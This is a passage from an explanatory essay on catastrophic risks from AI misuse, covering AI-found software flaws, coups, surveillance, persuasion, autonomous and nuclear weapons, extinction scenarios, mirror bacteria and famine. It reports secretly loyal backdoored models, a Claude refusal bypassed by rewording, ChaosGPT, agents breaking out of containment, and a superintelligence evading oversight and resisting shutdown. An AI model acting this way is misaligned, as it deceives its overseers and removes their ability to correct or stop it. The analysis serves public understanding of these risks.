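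Repairs have been much slower. The security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which had gained nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes since September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Someone has to read each report, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner.

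Comparing 217 with 37,966 exaggerates the problem, though. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no outsider has reviewed, and Anthropic had disclosed only 5,087 flaws to the people who could fix them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. By the end of November, confirmed patches had reached 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12 percent of the disclosed flaws, so the backlog is still large.

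Most flaws never do any harm. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with finding, attackers are known to have exploited two. But if the number of known flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, they exploit twice as many. Exploitation also tends to start quickly, with 71 percent starting within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

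Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its servers. Defenders also have advantages, because they can search their own source code, they often get the best models first, and one good patch can protect every user who installs it.

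Infrastructure benefits less from those advantages than phones and web browsers, which update themselves. Operators may run a pump or a substation for decades and often have to shut it down to change its software. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads* (Geller, 2026) describes a free AI scanning service that Wiz, a Google subsidiary, offers to infrastructure operators. The service should help them find weaknesses, but it doesn't help them pay for repairs.

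### Could a cyberattack threaten human survival?

80,000 Hours argues that even the worst cyberattack would not come close to causing extinction, and that cyberattacks threaten humanity's survival mainly by giving someone access to other weapons.

The first claim is well supported. The most extreme version of Lloyd's payments scenario costs $16 trillion, roughly 3 percent of world economic output over five years. Malicious software affects only the systems it can run on, and people can disconnect machines, rebuild them or do without them. The best counterargument is that AI agents might keep attacking during repairs, as the Russian-linked spies' agents kept rebuilding their tools, and make an outage last far longer than any in the past. Even then, most deaths would come from the loss of food and clean water, and they would have to continue across most of the world for years to threaten human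 survival.

The second claim is right about extinction but too narrow for catastrophic misuse in general. An attack on a power grid or a payments system could cause more than $100 billion in damage without any other weapon. It could also make another disaster worse, for example by disabling hospitals during an epidemic.

A hacker might also gain access to other weapons, such as AI models or nuclear arsenals (through their command systems). Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, though not to copy it. None of them worked. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without the developer watching and remove its safeguards, including those against biological weapons.

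## War, repression and seizure of power with AI

Developers design safeguards mainly to stop outsiders such as terrorists and criminals. These safeguards do much less to stop a president, a general or the head of an AI company, who may own the model or have the authority to write or change its rules. People in power also already have soldiers, money and legal authority, so they could do more with a little help from AI than outsiders could. They could use it to seize more power, stop the population from removing them, or fight a war.

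### Seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group take over a country. The argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed many other people's cooperation. A dictator can't personally arrest protesters, collect taxes and guard the palace, and the people who do these things sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

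Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has never been a dependable check, though. Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989, and many coups have succeeded with a small force because the rest of the army waited to see who would win. This history suggests that AI would remove a weaker protection than the argument implies, and that plotters might need machines to replace only a few units.

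Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. Some governments already use it for office work that once took whole teams. Soldiers are harder to replace. Drones can kill people, but holding a parliament building or guarding thousands of prisoners would take robots that no army has in large numbers. An army would also notice if its government began to replace it. In a chapter on military AI that predates today's AI agents, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke expect technical, organisational and cultural obstacles to slow most armies in adopting AI, and think that early accidents could put commanders off using it.

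Replacing people with AI would help a plotter only if the AI obeyed the plotter rather than the law. Soldiers in many countries swear to uphold a constitution, but a head of state could openly order that military AI systems obey him or her instead. Courts, legislators and officers would see such an order and could resist it, but they might not if it came during an emergency or as one of many small steps.

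Secret loyalty would avoid that resistance. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person take power. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems that armies and ministries use. Auditors might miss the loyalty, because the model would act on it only in a situation that had not yet occurred.

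But the plotter would be relying on training methods that often fail. Users regularly get models to break their developers' rules, so someone might also get a secretly loyal model to disobey the plotter. And if the AI turned out to have aims of its own, a ruler who had relied on it to control the population would have few people left to help rein it in.

The leaders of one company or government project could have exclusive access to AI well ahead of everyone else's, and set thousands of copies to planning, hacking and designing weapons before outsiders knew what it could do. Such a lead might be short. Even open-weight models are only months behind on AISI's hacking tests. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin doubts that a company could keep a decisive advance to itself for long enough. But a coup can be over in days,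 and a lead could grow if AI sped up AI research.

A plotter doesn't need all of these advantages. A president whose forces openly obey only the president doesn't need secret loyalties or a better model than everyone else's. But every such seizure of power requires AI to do much of the work of soldiers and officials, so a good early warning would be a government replacing people with AI in jobs where refusing orders could stop a takeover.

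### Watching a population

In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a country of 16 million, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. AI could make surveillance on that scale much cheaper.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and infers secret meetings. An AI model writes a dossier on any number an officer enters, and the consultant removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban didn't shut it down.

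Other cases involved intelligence work. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has gone from many teams to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to translate messages in real time while trying to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria.

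Claude's refusals blocked only some of this work. It refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China, but after the user changed the request, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In Iran, it refused explicit requests for profiling but helped build much of the surveillance software.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it doesn't say how many arrests followed. The governments involved repressed their opponents long before they had AI. Still, the cases are good evidence that one person can now do surveillance work that used to take a department. Someone has to make the arrests, so a regime that watches everyone may still depend on its police.

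Democracies could also move in this direction. In one of Martin's scenarios, terrorists use AI to carry out repeated mass attacks, and frightened governments introduce surveillance that they call temporary but never end. Martin thinks wider police powers are much more likely than outright totalitarianism, because courts, interest groups and public opinion would resist. Still, surveillance that might catch a lone attacker would also be useful to a future dictator, so preventing attacks can conflict with preventing dictatorship.

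### Persuading a population

A government that could change people's minds would have less need to arrest them. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence about how easily AI could change minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations, most of them about British policy. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

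The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some users' chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Support for the policy moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to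 distinguish from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved support by 21 points.

Openings for covert persuasion were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen the chatbot mention basic income, and 40 percent never did, even though the researchers added features that encouraged economic topics. This explains only part of the gap between covert persuasion and open conversation, because a passing remark is also less persuasive than a whole conversation. On a broader three-question scale, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If it affected only the 60 percent who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.06, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

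The two experiments are compatible because AI is very persuasive when people argue about politics with it, but they seldom do so unless a researcher pays them. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

Real propagandists have had the same trouble finding an audience. Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude, and most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine interest. One French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and the articles drew hardly any visible response. The largest real audiences came through state media, which already had listeners and viewers.

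A government that controls schools and broadcasting could therefore have more influence than either the propagandists or the covert chatbot, by making citizens talk to a persuasive AI every week and blocking sources that contradict it. Neither experiment tested those conditions. People might come to believe what they heard or only learn to repeat it, but repetition could be enough for a regime that mainly needs its opponents to feel alone.

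Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could also pass to AI companies if both sides in a political contest use the same few models, because those companies decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one soon, because production limits and costs made swarms a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction.

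Limited production is a weaker reason than it used to be for doubting that drones could kill a million people. If one drone in ten killed somebody, that would take ten million drones. Ukraine alone reported making about two million in 2024, although most needed human pilots, and defenders jam or shoot down many drones. A state with nuclear weapons could still kill a million people more quickly with those than with drones.

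The software is also becoming easier to write. Anthropic found a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, using Claude to develop a swarm of exploding drones. They designed it so that an onboard model could choose targets, including people, and trigger detonation with no human involved. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any use in combat.

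Autonomous weapons could do serious harm while killing far fewer than a million people. Martin argues that they lower the threshold for starting a war. One likely reason is that leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers. Governments could also use them at home to replace troops who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Nuclear decisions and deterrence

Maas and colleagues considered the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous than drone swarms. Nuclear weapons already exist, so if AI made their use more likely, it would increase the risk of mass death, including from the famine that could follow.

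AI can affect a nuclear decision without controlling the launch. In one of Martin's scenarios, an automated monitoring system mistakes a Russian exercise for a drone attack, NATO strikes first, and the war becomes nuclear. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of five American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. A model might not make that judgement. Nobody has sensor data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train it on tests, simulations and past false alarms.

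AI could also make these decisions safer. It could compare more sources than an officer can, detect a faulty sensor, or give leaders a few more minutes to think. Martin believes automating nuclear command risks rapid escalation, but is unsure whether other uses of AI in strategic command would increase or reduce the danger overall.

Whether AI makes a mistaken launch less likely depends partly on how much leaders trust the warning system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 false alarms a decade and leaders have a 0.01 percent chance of launching in response to each. The risk of a mistaken launch is then about 1 percent a decade. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to one and leaders remain as sceptical as before, the risk falls to 0.01 percent. But if they trust the improved system more and have a 5 percent chance of launching in response to that one false alarm, the risk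 rises to 5 percent, five times the original risk.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would rule out an automatic launch, but it wouldn't stop a human from launching on bad advice from an AI.

New weapons could also weaken deterrence, which relies on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. If a country had 200 hidden missiles, an attacker that could find and destroy 90 percent of them would still face 20. An attacker that could destroy 99 percent would face only two, which missile defences might stop. AI could help an attacker by searching sensor data for submarines and mobile launchers, or by improving missiles and defences. A country that feared losing its missiles might launch them at the first warning of an attack.

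Martin suggests that a government might start a war because it expects a rival to gain an unbeatable lead from AI, even if that expectation is wrong. Faster research would add to the fear by leaving rivals little time to respond. In Martin's example, drones and the factories to mass-produce them go from concept to early production in one year instead of the usual fifteen.

But a disarming strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. The defender could also use AI to hide its missiles better. Even two surviving missiles could destroy two cities, a loss most leaders would consider unacceptable.

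### Harm that death counts miss

A tyranny may cause few deaths compared with a large war. By expected annual deaths, a world government that killed 10,000 opponents a year would rank far below danger A in the earlier example, which kills 200,000. It would rank no higher even if it were permanent, and therefore an existential catastrophe.

Analysts can include lost freedom only by assuming how bad it is. Suppose 8 billion people live under such a regime for 100 years, and each year of life is worth 10 percent less than it would be in freedom. The total loss equals 80 billion years of life, or 2 billion deaths that each come 40 years early. If such a regime had a 0.01 percent chance of taking power each year, it would count as 200,000 expected deaths a year, the same as danger A. Assuming a loss of 1 percent instead would give 20,000, and assuming 50 percent would give a million.

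Martin scores each scenario out of 10 for plausibility and separately for severity, rather than ranking scenarios by deaths. A severity score of 10 means certain existential catastrophe.

| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A totalitarian state with a large lead in AI conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| A totalitarian ideology spreads through propaganda and economic dependence | 3 | 5 |
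| Emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Mass unemployment leaves most people with no leverage over a small elite | 6 | 4 |
| An automated system's mistake leads to nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
| Great powers fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |

Martin acknowledges that the scores are intuitions, and they don't translate well into probabilities. A 7 for nuclear war, for example, is hard to reconcile with Martin's view that such a war probably would not cause extinction. The reasoning behind the low plausibility rating for world tyranny is more useful than the scores. It concerns how such a regime could take over and survive.

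### How long a tyranny could last

Tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, when insiders turned on the ruler, when the population rebelled, and when foreign armies won. AI could protect a regime against plots and rebellions through surveillance and forces that don't change sides. It would be less help when the ruler died, although AI systems could keep enforcing the old ruler's instructions while the heirs fought for control of the systems.

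The regime would still have foreign rivals unless it ruled the whole world, which no state has come close to doing. Martin expects competing powers, the spread of AI to several countries, cultural differences and persistent dissent to prevent global rule. A world tyranny seems especially hard to construct without a war.

Even a large gain in stability would not make a regime permanent. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.2 percent, the regime would have an 82 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about two chances in a billion of lasting 10,000 years. To be permanent, it would need to reduce the risk almost to zero and keep it there. AI short of superintelligence probably couldn't achieve that, because it would still depend on chips, electricity and repairs, and people would keep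 finding ways around its rules.

A dictatorship that lasted until the first superintelligence was built, and controlled it, might be able to make its rule permanent. If a regime had a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it would have an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty. The same dictatorship would therefore threaten humanity's long-term prospects more if it took power shortly before superintelligence than if it did so half a century earlier.

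## Whether misuse could end humanity or its prospects

A dictatorship that never fell would end humanity's prospects while leaving most people alive. Misuse could also end those prospects by killing everyone, or by killing so many people that the survivors never rebuilt. Either death toll would be much harder to cause than one in the millions or even billions.

For misuse to cause extinction, someone would have to intend it or bring it about by mistake. They would need a means of killing nearly everyone that could reach people on remote islands and in polar research stations. The few survivors would then have to die out instead of recovering. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, adds that humanity would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

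### Killing nearly everyone

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of its victims would leave 800,000 people alive even if all 8 billion caught it. In practice, some people would never catch it:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If the same disease reached 95 percent of the world, about 400 million people would survive, nearly all of them because they escaped infection. At that point, the number of survivors depends far more on how many people the disease infects than on what share of them it kills, and it has more trouble spreading once people know what is happening. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to shipping, and nobody there died of the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A disease that spread widely before anyone fell ill would leave less time to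 isolate.

The worst epidemics on record are those Europeans carried to the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90 percent of the indigenous population, which still left millions of survivors. Disease played a part in only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. This is less reassuring about engineered diseases, because an attacker might want a pathogen that wipes out its hosts, which natural selection doesn't favour.

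Nuclear war would kill most of its victims through famine, as smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and crops failed. One research team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Another expects less smoke and a milder outcome. Even under the worse estimate, about 3 billion people would survive. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* limits its conclusion to present arsenals. The world has about 12,500 warheads today but had more than 70,000 in the 1980s, and could build that many again.

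### Who would want it

Very few people want everyone dead, themselves included. Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most groups, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it hoped to spare its own several thousand members. Even if it had fully succeeded, enough people would have survived to found a new population. Any group that wants to kill outsiders and live must likewise protect some people from its own weapon.

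A lone individual might make no such exception. In April 2023 someone set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful bombs and posted threats on Twitter. This was probably a stunt, and the agent was nowhere near capable of doing it, but people will very likely give more capable agents the same instruction.

Misuse of AI might also cause an extinction that nobody intended. An attacker might release a disease expecting it to stay in one region, or two governments might escalate a war that neither wanted. Such mistakes could kill billions, but it is hard to see how they would also kill the most isolated people unless the weapon could spread to them by itself.

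### The RAND study

In May 2025 the American research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the few attempts to work through these obstacles in detail. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would try. Most of their reasoning also applies to a person using AI, who would face the same physical obstacles.

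Researchers have ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched every warhead, people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Vermeer's team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report at length. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle to extinction was the communities that would cut themselves off, because an attacker would have to find and kill them separately. By then the power stations and data centres that today's AI depends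 on would almost certainly have shut down.

The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat", but admitted it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

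The climate plot seems the least likely of the three to succeed in practice, because it would be hard to hide. In 2018 scientists studying air samples found that somebody was releasing more than 10,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas that destroys ozone, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The climate plot would need a total of over ten thousand times that yearly amount. Other governments would have years to notice and could bomb the factories.

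RAND concluded that an AI would need four abilities to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- It would have to have extinction as its objective.
- It would have to control important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection.
- It would have to keep running without human maintainers.

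A human attacker could supply the goal of human extinction and perhaps recruit some helpers. The hardest part would be killing the survivors once most people were dead. The attacker would then need machines that could generate power, repair themselves and travel to distant settlements, and no such system exists. Unless the weapon killed everyone on its own, misuse would probably fail to cause extinction.

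Attackers could combine methods, however. RAND points out that a pathogen would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people survived. It also warns that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But RAND found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it.

The study's hypothesis was easy to defend because a scenario has to be very well understood before anyone can call it conclusive. Failing to describe one is only modest evidence that none exists. Vermeer nevertheless concludes that the world should not halt AI development over so uncertain a danger, since people value what AI can do for them. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research, all of which would be useful even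 if AI never threatened extinction.

### Control instead of killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thinks RAND overlooked an easier route to extinction, which is to take control of the world first and kill everyone later. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI, or a team led by one, could exterminate everyone by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of.

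One commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND had asked whether AI could kill everyone, and being in control doesn't make a nuclear weapon more destructive. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order part of the population to kill the rest. History supports the Observatory's answer. After the Netherlands surrendered, the German occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews there, which they could not have done without controlling the country.

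The Rotterdam comparison is less convincing as evidence of how little force a takeover needs. The Dutch surrendered to a large army that had already overrun much of their territory, and an attacker with no army could not have occupied the country after the same bombing.

The argument also applies much better to an AI with its own aims than to misuse. A person who ruled the world would have servants, supporters and probably a family, and would rarely have a reason to kill them all, so a human takeover is more likely to lead to a long tyranny than to extinction.

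### Would the survivors recover?

A disaster that killed 99 percent of people would leave 80 million, roughly the world's population three thousand years ago. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors and their descendants could do next.

The most cited work on this question is by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. Suppose a nuclear war and the winter after it killed between 90 and 99.99 percent of humanity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, she thinks humanity would still have about a 90 to 97 percent chance of recovering eventually. One reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If there were 100 groups and each had a 90 percent chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them would be

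0.9^100 ≈ 0.003 percent

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the groups would die out independently. If there were also a 5 percent chance that a single cause, such as a disease still in circulation, would kill every group, the total risk would be slightly over 5 percent, and the number of groups would hardly matter.

*Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), from 80,000 Hours, discusses a scenario in which a ten-year nuclear winter starves all the survivors before they learn to feed themselves. Rodriguez doubts this would happen because disasters hit unevenly, and some regions might be largely unaffected. She thinks as few as 300 people could be enough to restore the population.

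Natural disasters would probably not wipe out humanity during a slow recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. Over ten thousand years, the chance would be at most about 1.1 percent. A few thousand people living in one valley would be more vulnerable than the early humans on whom the estimate is based, who were spread over several continents.

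The larger uncertainties are about how survivors would behave and whether they could rebuild. Rodriguez called her study of direct extinction a first step, and she left out the chance that technology would stagnate forever. Survivors might inherit the weapons that caused the collapse and fight over what was left. They would have books and scrap metal, but earlier generations have burned most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. It is unclear how much that would hold them back, since no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

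People also disagree about what would count as recovery. A reader of Rodriguez's follow-up post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, asked whether it meant a stable society making technical progress, a return to today's income per person, or technology beyond today's. The chance of reaching each may be quite different. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a collapse with no recovery extremely improbable, but they cite Rodriguez for this, so their view isn't independent support.

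Her estimate still leaves a 3 to 10 percent chance that humanity would never recover, which is large given the stakes. This suggests that an attack that killed nearly everyone would be an existential danger even if it could not realistically kill the last survivors.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could avoid several of these obstacles. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

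In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The scientists urged that nobody create these bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO accepts that mirror bacteria could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. It considers treatments for people extremely difficult to develop and supply, and thinks protecting every affected species is probably impossible.

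If the warning is right, isolation would protect people much less from mirror bacteria than from an ordinary epidemic. The bacteria could spread through soil, water and wildlife, and destroy crops as well as infect people. An attacker would not have to track down survivors, and someone could cause extinction without intending to. John Glass, one of the 38 scientists behind the warning, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the group could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

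Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects them to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) supports this view with mathematical models in which mirror organisms find too little usable food and established life outcompetes them.

Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, reply that the result depends on how the bacteria die. Mirror bacteria fail to establish themselves in models where they die off as easily as natural ones, but they can invade when the same models include predators that eat only natural bacteria. Several of the commenters also worked on the original warning, so they aren't neutral, but they rely on their opponents' own calculations. The reply seems strong enough that the danger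 can't be ruled out, though it doesn't show that mirror bacteria would overrun the world, and testing this directly would require making them.

WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts expect it could become possible within the next few decades. AI that speeds up biology could make it possible sooner. Kalra and colleagues suggest that people might go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own containment, or imagine a weapon they can control. Only those seeking a weapon would be misusing AI in the sense of intending harm, but the others could cause the same disaster. Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to come before the first successful experiment, because by then it might already be too late for containment.

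### Why many people fear misaligned superintelligence more

Many researchers who worry about extinction consider a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with what people want, a greater threat than any form of misuse. *Extinction of the human species* describes losing control of such a system as the scenario most directly linked to extinction.

The main reason is that a superintelligence could keep trying. It could look for survivors, work out why its first method had failed and try another, whereas a pathogen can't seek out an island it hasn't reached and a missile can't be aimed again after it explodes. Killing 90 percent of people once would leave about 800 million alive, but killing 90 percent of those remaining ten times in a row would leave, on average, fewer than one.

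A superintelligence might also have all four of the abilities on RAND's list, including the ability to maintain its own machines. If it didn't care about people, it would not need extinction as its objective, because it might kill everyone as a side effect of altering the Earth's environment on a huge scale for some other purpose. A human attacker, by contrast, has to keep wanting everyone dead and can lose their nerve, be betrayed by an accomplice or be killed by their own weapon.

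Some researchers think this outcome is likely. One quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects AI to surpass people in every area within roughly five years and thinks extinction could be more likely than not, either suddenly or through a gradual loss of power. Going by the median answers in a 2019 survey that Martin analyses, researchers assigned about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and other scenarios rather than to the standard takeover stories. Their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

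Sceptics answer that nobody has built a superintelligence, so its existence and aims are conjecture. Vermeer finds pandemics and nuclear war more "real, tangible" than AI doom. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* treats other harms from AI as more urgent. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

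That judgement is already becoming outdated. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of containment, and its models have worked unaided for many hours to take over AISI's hardest test network. Both events show progress on some of the missing abilities, though they fall far short of a takeover and don't show that an AI wants power.

The sceptics' point also does little to help rank the two dangers, because extinction by misuse is conjecture too. It requires a weapon nobody has made and an attacker nobody has identified. A superintelligence that wanted to wipe out humanity would be far more likely to succeed than a human who wanted to. People still disagree about how likely such a system is to exist and to have that aim.

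Misuse and misalignment can also overlap. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can lead to misalignment if someone corrupts the process that trains an AI. An obedient superintelligence given ChaosGPT's instruction would be doing exactly what its user asked, but its victims would face the same persistent enemy as if it were misaligned.

### Misuse as a risk factor

Misuse might contribute more to existential risk by making other disasters likelier than by killing everyone directly. Ord measures the contribution of a risk factor as a difference:

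contribution = existential risk with the factor as it is now − existential risk with the factor as low as it could be

He guesses that war between great powers may account for as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk. Most of that would come indirectly, for instance from the weapons that countries at war might develop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI misuse has a 0.01 percent chance of directly causing extinction this century and also raises the chance of a great-power war from 20 to 22 percent. If such a war adds 5 percentage points to existential risk, misuse indirectly adds 2 percent of 5 points, or 0.1 points, which is ten times the direct risk.

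A cyberattack or an epidemic could start a war if a government blamed the wrong country. Either could also speed up the race to build advanced AI. A government that had suffered an AI-assisted attack might rush its own systems into service as a defence, and a developer might hurry if a rival stole its leading model. Grey and Segerie describe such races as risk amplifiers, because competitors feel pressure to release systems before testing them properly. A limited act of misuse could therefore contribute to the release of a misaligned superintelligence, the outcome that many researchers fear most.

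Misuse could also leave people without the resources to handle the next emergency. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that can't deflect an asteroid. Martin worries about a slower decline, in which cheap and destructive weapons spread so widely that civilisation is permanently vulnerable. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks total extinction would be very hard to bring about, even through several disasters combined.

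A disaster can also make the world safer. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands might persuade governments to slow down and test their systems more carefully. Much would depend on whom they blamed. Rival governments could treat a sect as a common enemy, but they would have a new reason to race to build more powerful AI if they blamed each other.

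## Famine and other dangers that do not threaten humanity's survival

Famine kills people every year, whereas no known misuse of AI has yet caused a catastrophe. Famine on its present scale does not threaten humanity's survival, but it may still deserve more money and attention than a disaster that might never happen.

### What counts as a famine

The official definition comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, governments and charities use to measure hunger. According to IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it reaches three thresholds:

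- At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, which usually means dangerously thin for their height.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

At that death rate, a town of 100,000 would lose 20 people a day, or about 7 percent of its population in a year. Analysts can also classify a famine on "reasonable evidence" if an area has clearly reached two of the thresholds and probably reached the third. People can also starve outside a famine, and the IPC uses the word "Catastrophe" for starving households wherever they live.

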